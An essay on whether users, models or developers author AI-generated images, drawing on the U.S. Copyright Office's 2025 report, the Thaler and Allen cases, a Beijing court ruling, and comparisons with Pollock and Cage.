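In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office describes asking Google's chatbot Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with stormy weather and "highly detailed wood." The picture showed the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the wood, and a human hand held the newspaper. The Office hadn't asked for a hand, presumably no engineer at Google had planned one, and nobody has explained what in the network's weights led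 to it.

### Three conclusions from the same gap

Some people would conclude that the model is the author of such a picture. They would reason that the user, the engineers and the photographers whose work was in the training data didn't determine that a human hand would hold the newspaper, so the model must have. McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings (2019), in *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art*, make a similar point about programs that learn and adapt. Such a program can do things its programmer never anticipated, and they think common sense should then recognize it as at least a partial author. They add that common sense about authorship may depend on culture.

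The argument that a model is the author because nobody can trace the path from prompt to output assumes that whatever determines the details of a work is its author. But a kaleidoscope determines the details of its patterns, and nobody calls it an artist. Someone could reply that the model evaluates alternatives, as AlphaGo did, but that reply relies on a claim about how the model works, not on the fact that nobody can trace the path.

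Others conclude only that the user is not the author. The law professor Daniel Gervais, whom the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, imagines going into a gallery to look for a picture of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance. He may find a painting that fits, but that doesn't make him its author. The premise is that a prompt contributes an idea and gives the user no control over how the idea becomes a picture. This may be true of someone who types three words but not of someone who works on an image for a month. Even if it is true, somebody or something else could be the author.

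It is also possible that the picture has no author. If an author must both produce the hand and be able to take responsibility for it, nobody qualifies, because the model that produced the hand can't take responsibility for it and the user, who can take responsibility for the picture, didn't choose the hand. The hand would then have no author, just as the shape of a framed piece of driftwood has none.

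This conclusion holds only if nobody in the background qualifies as the author either. Burk (2020) argues in *Thirty-Six Views of Copyright Authorship, by Jackson Pollock* that AI systems seem to have no author behind them only when people look at the machines in isolation from the "rich web of human effort" that supports them. Burk writes that the simplest answer is to credit whoever designed, programmed or deployed the machine, as we would credit whoever played a saxophone.

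In 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, a picture generated by a neural network, for $432,500. McCormack and colleagues report that Obvious, the Paris collective behind it, had relied largely on code by a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, who got neither credit nor a share of the money. Barrat had in turn built on other people's code and ideas. His complaint was about what each person had contributed, so a complete explanation of how the network produced the portrait wouldn't have settled it.

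### Authors who answer for their choices

If authors have to answer for their choices, the lack of an explanation weakens a machine's claim to authorship. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) describes authorship as a position of "giving and asking for reasons." An author can defend the work, respond to challenges, revise or withdraw it, and bear the consequences. A maker that can't do this for any of its choices is less of an author. Under the Lovelace Test, by contrast, the missing explanation counts in the machine's favor.

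Cao builds on the idea of meaningful human control, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed for autonomous systems. It has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and there must be an identifiable person who understands what the system can do and their own role in using it. Cao thinks the condition about reasons needs changing for art, because artists often find out what they want only while they are working. On Cao's revised account, authorship requires that:

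- the creator's reasons can form and change during the work;
- the creator considers new reasons and accepts or rejects them, and doesn't just drift toward whatever the system offers;
- those reasons actually change how the work develops;
- the creator can refuse the system's default direction and take one it didn't offer.

Suppose an illustrator is making a children's book about a cat, and an image generator gives the cat a human hand. She first takes it for a mistake, but then thinks the cat could be a man under a spell, so she keeps the hand and adds a pair of men's shoes by the door. When the generator keeps making the cat look cheerful, she rejects the pictures and draws the face herself. Another user gets the same hand, generates 50 more pictures and keeps the prettiest one.

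Neither can trace how the hand came about. But the illustrator meets all four conditions and can explain the hand's role in her book, while the other user has done little more than choose. So people can judge who is an author, at least in clear cases, without tracing the computation. Cao doesn't treat the conditions as sufficient for authorship, and also rejects simpler tests, such as how much someone did by hand, who had the first idea or who made the final choice.

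The difference between the two users isn't always clear. Cao warns that a system that predicts what its users like can narrow their choices without their noticing. It offers a style they have accepted before, they accept it again, and the new data moves its next prediction closer to their old taste. Cao writes that a system may know that someone used to like blue without understanding why she has reason to use it in this work.

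Cao suggests questions for creators to ask themselves, such as which impressive-looking outputs they would still reject. These questions may help an honest artist, but the answers are weak evidence for anyone else, since people in the choice-blindness experiments fluently defended choices they had never made. Dated drafts and a record of rejected versions would be better evidence that someone's reasons shaped a work.

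### Whether a machine could answer for its work

A chatbot can already do part of what Cao asks of an author. If an editor objects that the lighthouse keeper has no motive for lying to his daughter, the chatbot will offer one and rewrite the scene to fit. But that motive may have played no part in producing the first version. The chatbot will also face no consequences if the story libels a real lighthouse keeper. Cao holds that a human being must be accountable for the output even when the process behind it is opaque.

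Authorship can't require authors to know what caused their choices, because people often don't know. A novelist may be wrong about why the keeper's lie occurred to her. She can still take responsibility for it, and if she says that the keeper lies to protect his daughter, she has a reason to cut a later chapter in which he abandons her. Cao allows for tacit judgments that an artist can't immediately put into words.

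McCormack and colleagues consider what a machine would need to be more than a tool, using the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between two kinds of autonomy. The first belongs to systems that organize and regulate themselves, as living bodies do. The second involves intentions, beliefs and desires, and Boden ties it to human freedom. McCormack and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have the second kind. If that autonomy depends on free will, they say, the machine would have to choose to make art without anyone having explicitly programmed it to.

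They found no evidence of such intentions in the type of network that produced the Belamy portrait, which consists of one network that generates images and another that is trained to tell them from real ones. They write that "an AI created this artwork" may be literally true, but that it implies little more agency than "a word processor created a letter." This comparison goes too far, because a word processor prints the words somebody typed, whereas an image generator can add a hand nobody asked for. Their paper also predates today's language models, some of which seem to prepare a rhyme before they reach the end of the line. It is unsettled whether such preparation amounts to an intention, and researchers could make progress on that question only by finding out more about what the models compute.

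The philosopher Caterina Moruzzi makes a different case against treating AI as an author in *Creative AI* (2018), which describes music composition programs as an extension of the composer's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of how a forgetful man remembers things. If a composition program is part of a composer's thinking in this way, it isn't a second author.

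On this view it doesn't matter that the program is opaque, since composers can't inspect their own brains either. But the notebook helps the forgetful man because it contains what he wrote. The hand in the cat picture didn't come from the user, so it is hard to see how it was part of her thinking when it first appeared. The hand could become part of her thinking later, as it did for the illustrator.

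Studies that Cao cites suggest that the public gives creators less credit the more outside help they had. In one from 2025, this decline didn't depend entirely on whether the helper was a human or an AI. In a 2020 study, describing an AI as an agent shifted some of the credit and responsibility from the artist to the technology's developers, although the artist's role hadn't changed.

### Pollock's paint and Cage's coins

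Many artists work on impulse or by chance and may have no reasons to give for particular details. Jackson Pollock, who dripped and threw paint onto canvases on the floor, wrote that he was "not aware" of what he was doing while he was "in" a painting. If authors must answer for their choices, Pollock might not seem to be the author of his paintings.

Pollock said in a radio interview that he could control the flow of the paint to a great extent, and he denied that accident played a part. Even if he couldn't have said why he flicked his wrist to the left, he saw where the paint landed before he threw more. He could add to an area that looked thin or abandon a canvas that wasn't working. The U.S. Copyright Office similarly points out that Pollock chose the colors, the number of layers, the depth of texture and the placement of each addition, and carried out these choices with his own body.

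The composer John Cage is a harder case because he deliberately gave up this control. For *Music of Changes*, a piano piece from 1951, he drew up charts of sounds, durations and loudness. He then tossed coins to select one of the 64 figures of the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, and each figure corresponded to one of the 64 cells in a chart. Half the cells in the sound charts were silences. Cage often said that he asked questions where other composers made choices, and he wanted to keep his own taste and memory out of the result.

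We can fully explain why one sound follows another in Cage's piece, because coin tosses determined the order. His method left no artistic reason for that order. Nobody can explain the cat's human hand, and this is a gap in our knowledge rather than a result of method, so we can't yet tell whether an explanation would include anything like a reason.

Cage could answer for the charts, for using coins and for leaving the results alone, but not for why a particular note comes where it does. By Cao's conditions, Beethoven was more fully the author of the order of his notes than Cage was, and Cage might well have agreed. Cage was still the author of the piece as a whole, because he invented the procedure and wrote every sound it could select.

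Like Cage, someone who types a prompt starts a process and accepts what comes out, but the possible results usually come from a model that other people trained on other people's pictures. An artist who trained a small network only on her own drawings would have a better claim to be doing what Cage did.

Critics of the Copyright Office have cited Pollock against it. An article in the National Law Review argues that repeated prompting more or less reflects how many artists work, since they turn small random acts on the page or canvas into part of the whole. This fairly describes the illustrator with the cat. But Pollock could keep a good splash and paint over the one beside it. A user who can only accept or reject a whole picture can't do that, although newer tools allow something closer to it.

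### The Copyright Office on prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office published its report in January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to be its authors. The Office considers prompts to be instructions that convey ideas, and U.S. copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself.

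The Office relied on court cases about people who had someone else carry out their plans. In one, a man asked a printer to rescale and print a collection of maps, and he was the author because his directions were so specific that the printer only had to transcribe them. In another, an organization commissioned a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but a court held that these were only ideas. The Office said that an AI system might someday follow prompts so closely that its contribution became "rote or mechanical," but that current systems don't follow them that closely.

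The U.S. Copyright Office used a prompt for a picture of a cat to show how much prompts leave to the system. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, color, size or pose, so the system filled these in. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. The Office also compared revising a prompt many times to "re-rolling" dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them.

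The comparison with dice is only partly right, because changing a prompt changes the odds, which throwing a die again doesn't do. Suppose 5% of the pictures a system makes for "celadon owl pitcher" have yellow eyes, and adding "yellow eyes" to the prompt raises this to 80%. The user has gained a good deal of control over their color. The Office could reply that "yellow eyes" is still only an idea, and that the system decides the shade, the shape and everything else about the pitcher. That is true, but it makes control a matter of degree, and a very long prompt could determine many of those details. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a user should count as the author if the instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect the user's original conception.

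People can also put their own work into a system. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an image generator a hand-drawn picture of a masklike face with roses and a prompt asking for photorealism, and it produced a realistic, three-dimensional version of the drawing. The Office registered Kashtanova's copyright in the parts of the drawing that are clearly visible in the output, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds. It excluded the realistic lips and the lighting. The Office could decide this by comparing the two pictures, without tracing the path through the network.

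### Thaler and the machine as author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with the Copyright Office. He named his software, the Creativity Machine, as the author and said the picture was "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine." The office refused, and Thaler sued. A federal court ruled against him in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court did the same in 2025. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026).

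The appeals court based its decision on the Copyright Act, whose wording makes sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to an author's widow, widower or children. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether engineers can explain how Thaler's machine produced the picture, or whether philosophers agree that the machine was creative. The case therefore settles who can be an author under current U.S. copyright law, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine can originate anything.

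It also doesn't settle what happens when a person does more. Thaler later argued that he was himself the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court didn't consider the argument because he hadn't raised it with the Copyright Office in time.

### Allen and his 624 prompts

Jason Allen won the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. He says he entered prompts "at least 624 times." Each time, Midjourney returned four images. He eventually chose one, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The US Copyright Office refused his application for copyright in the whole picture, and he sued in September 2024.

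The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in January, doesn't deny that Allen contributed something. The Office had offered to consider registering his own changes if he gave up his claim to what Midjourney had generated, but he declined. The Office also accepts that his prompting took a lot of effort, but U.S. copyright doesn't reward effort as such.

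The Office argues that Midjourney's users had only loose control at the time. In its instructions, the company advised against very long prompts and warned that someone who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake. The Office also notes that there is no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th.

But those prompts may have affected Allen. If he looked at each set of images, worked out what was wrong and wrote the next prompt to fix it, his reasons developed over the whole series, as Cao's account requires. Those reasons could then have shaped the final picture through his last prompt, even if the software kept no record of the others. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Allen makes roughly this argument and describes his prompts as deliberate steps toward an image he had in mind.

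The argument's strength depends on the prompts, which Allen wouldn't show to the Office. He said that disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works. Keeping them secret may have been a sensible way to protect the picture's appeal, but it also withheld the best evidence that he was its author. Without the prompts, his clearest contribution was choosing the image. The 624 rounds would have produced 2,496 images, and 12 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of them, so almost all of the picture's detail came from the prompts and the software.

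Allen also argues that artists can adopt accidents as their own. He cites a 1951 decision about engravings of old paintings, in which the court remarked that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver could claim the result. The Office replies that the slip would still be the engraver's own work, and that nobody becomes the author of someone else's expression by approving it. Allen concedes that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

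The Colorado court seems not to have ruled by early December 2026. The law firm McBrayer had expected a decision in the second or third quarter, but Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still open in July. The ruling may have little bearing on current tools. The Office points out that the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025, which offer some ability to edit an image step by step in plain English. Someone who can replace the cat's human hand with a paw and leave the rest of the picture alone has a kind of control that Allen didn't have.

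### A Chinese court credits the user

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite conclusion, holding that a user was the author of an AI-generated picture. The user, a man named Li, had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. A blogger named Liu removed the watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court ordered Liu to apologize and pay Li 500 yuan, about $70.

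Li hadn't drawn any lines, and the court accepted that he hadn't told the model exactly how to draw them. But he had chosen and arranged the prompts, set the technical parameters, and adjusted both after seeing the first result until he was satisfied. The court therefore found that the picture reflected his aesthetic choices and personal judgment. It ruled out the model as the author because only people can be authors under Chinese law. It also ruled out the model's designers, who had made a tool and had no intention of creating this picture.

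The Beijing court and the U.S. Copyright Office largely agree on how the pictures were made. In both countries, the user chose words and settings, the model worked out the lines and colors, and nobody could follow how. They disagree about how much of a picture a person must determine to be its author. The court accepted choices that guided the result, while the Office requires control over the expression itself. Better tools for interpreting neural networks wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

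### Unpredictable, unexplained and uncontrolled

Discussions of these cases often confuse being unable to predict an output with being unable to explain it. Some commenters did this when they told the U.S. Copyright Office that AI systems are black boxes whose developers generally can't predict outputs or explain why they include certain elements. The Office repeats the phrase "black box" and notes that even experts have a limited ability to understand or predict what a model does. But it bases its decision about prompts on control, and it treats unpredictability as evidence that the user lacks control.

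The three can come apart:

| Case | Could this person predict the details? | Can anyone explain how they arose? | Did this person control them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollock throwing paint | Roughly | Mostly, from his movements and the paint | To a large extent |
| Cage tossing coins | No | Yes, from the coins and the charts | Only by writing the charts |
| A user entering a short prompt | No | Only in part | Only what the prompt settles |
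| The same user repeating the prompt with the same random numbers | Yes, almost exactly | Only in part | No more than before |
| A client commissioning a portrait | Roughly | The painter can explain many of them | Only in outline |

Being able to predict an output isn't enough to make someone its author. Midjourney lets users fix the seed, the starting value for its random numbers, and get nearly the same image when they repeat a prompt. They can then predict the second image, but they have no more control over its details than they had over those of the first. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts this distinction in its report, which bases authorship on how much the person controlled rather than on whether anyone could foresee the result. Its point about getting a different cat each time is therefore best read as a sign of how much the prompt left open. Fixing the seed would remove most of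 that variation, but the prompt would still leave the same details open.

In its court filing, the U.S. Copyright Office likewise says that randomness does not by itself bar registration. Randomness matters because it shows how much of the picture comes from Midjourney rather than the user.

Explaining the output wouldn't give the user control either. Suppose researchers found that the human hand appeared because most of the newspaper readers in the training pictures were people. The person who asked for a cat still wouldn't have chosen the hand. The Office mentions understanding once, when it says that someone who hires an artist, unlike someone who prompts an AI, can oversee, direct and understand the artist's contributions. But a client doesn't become the author of a portrait by understanding every decision the painter makes.
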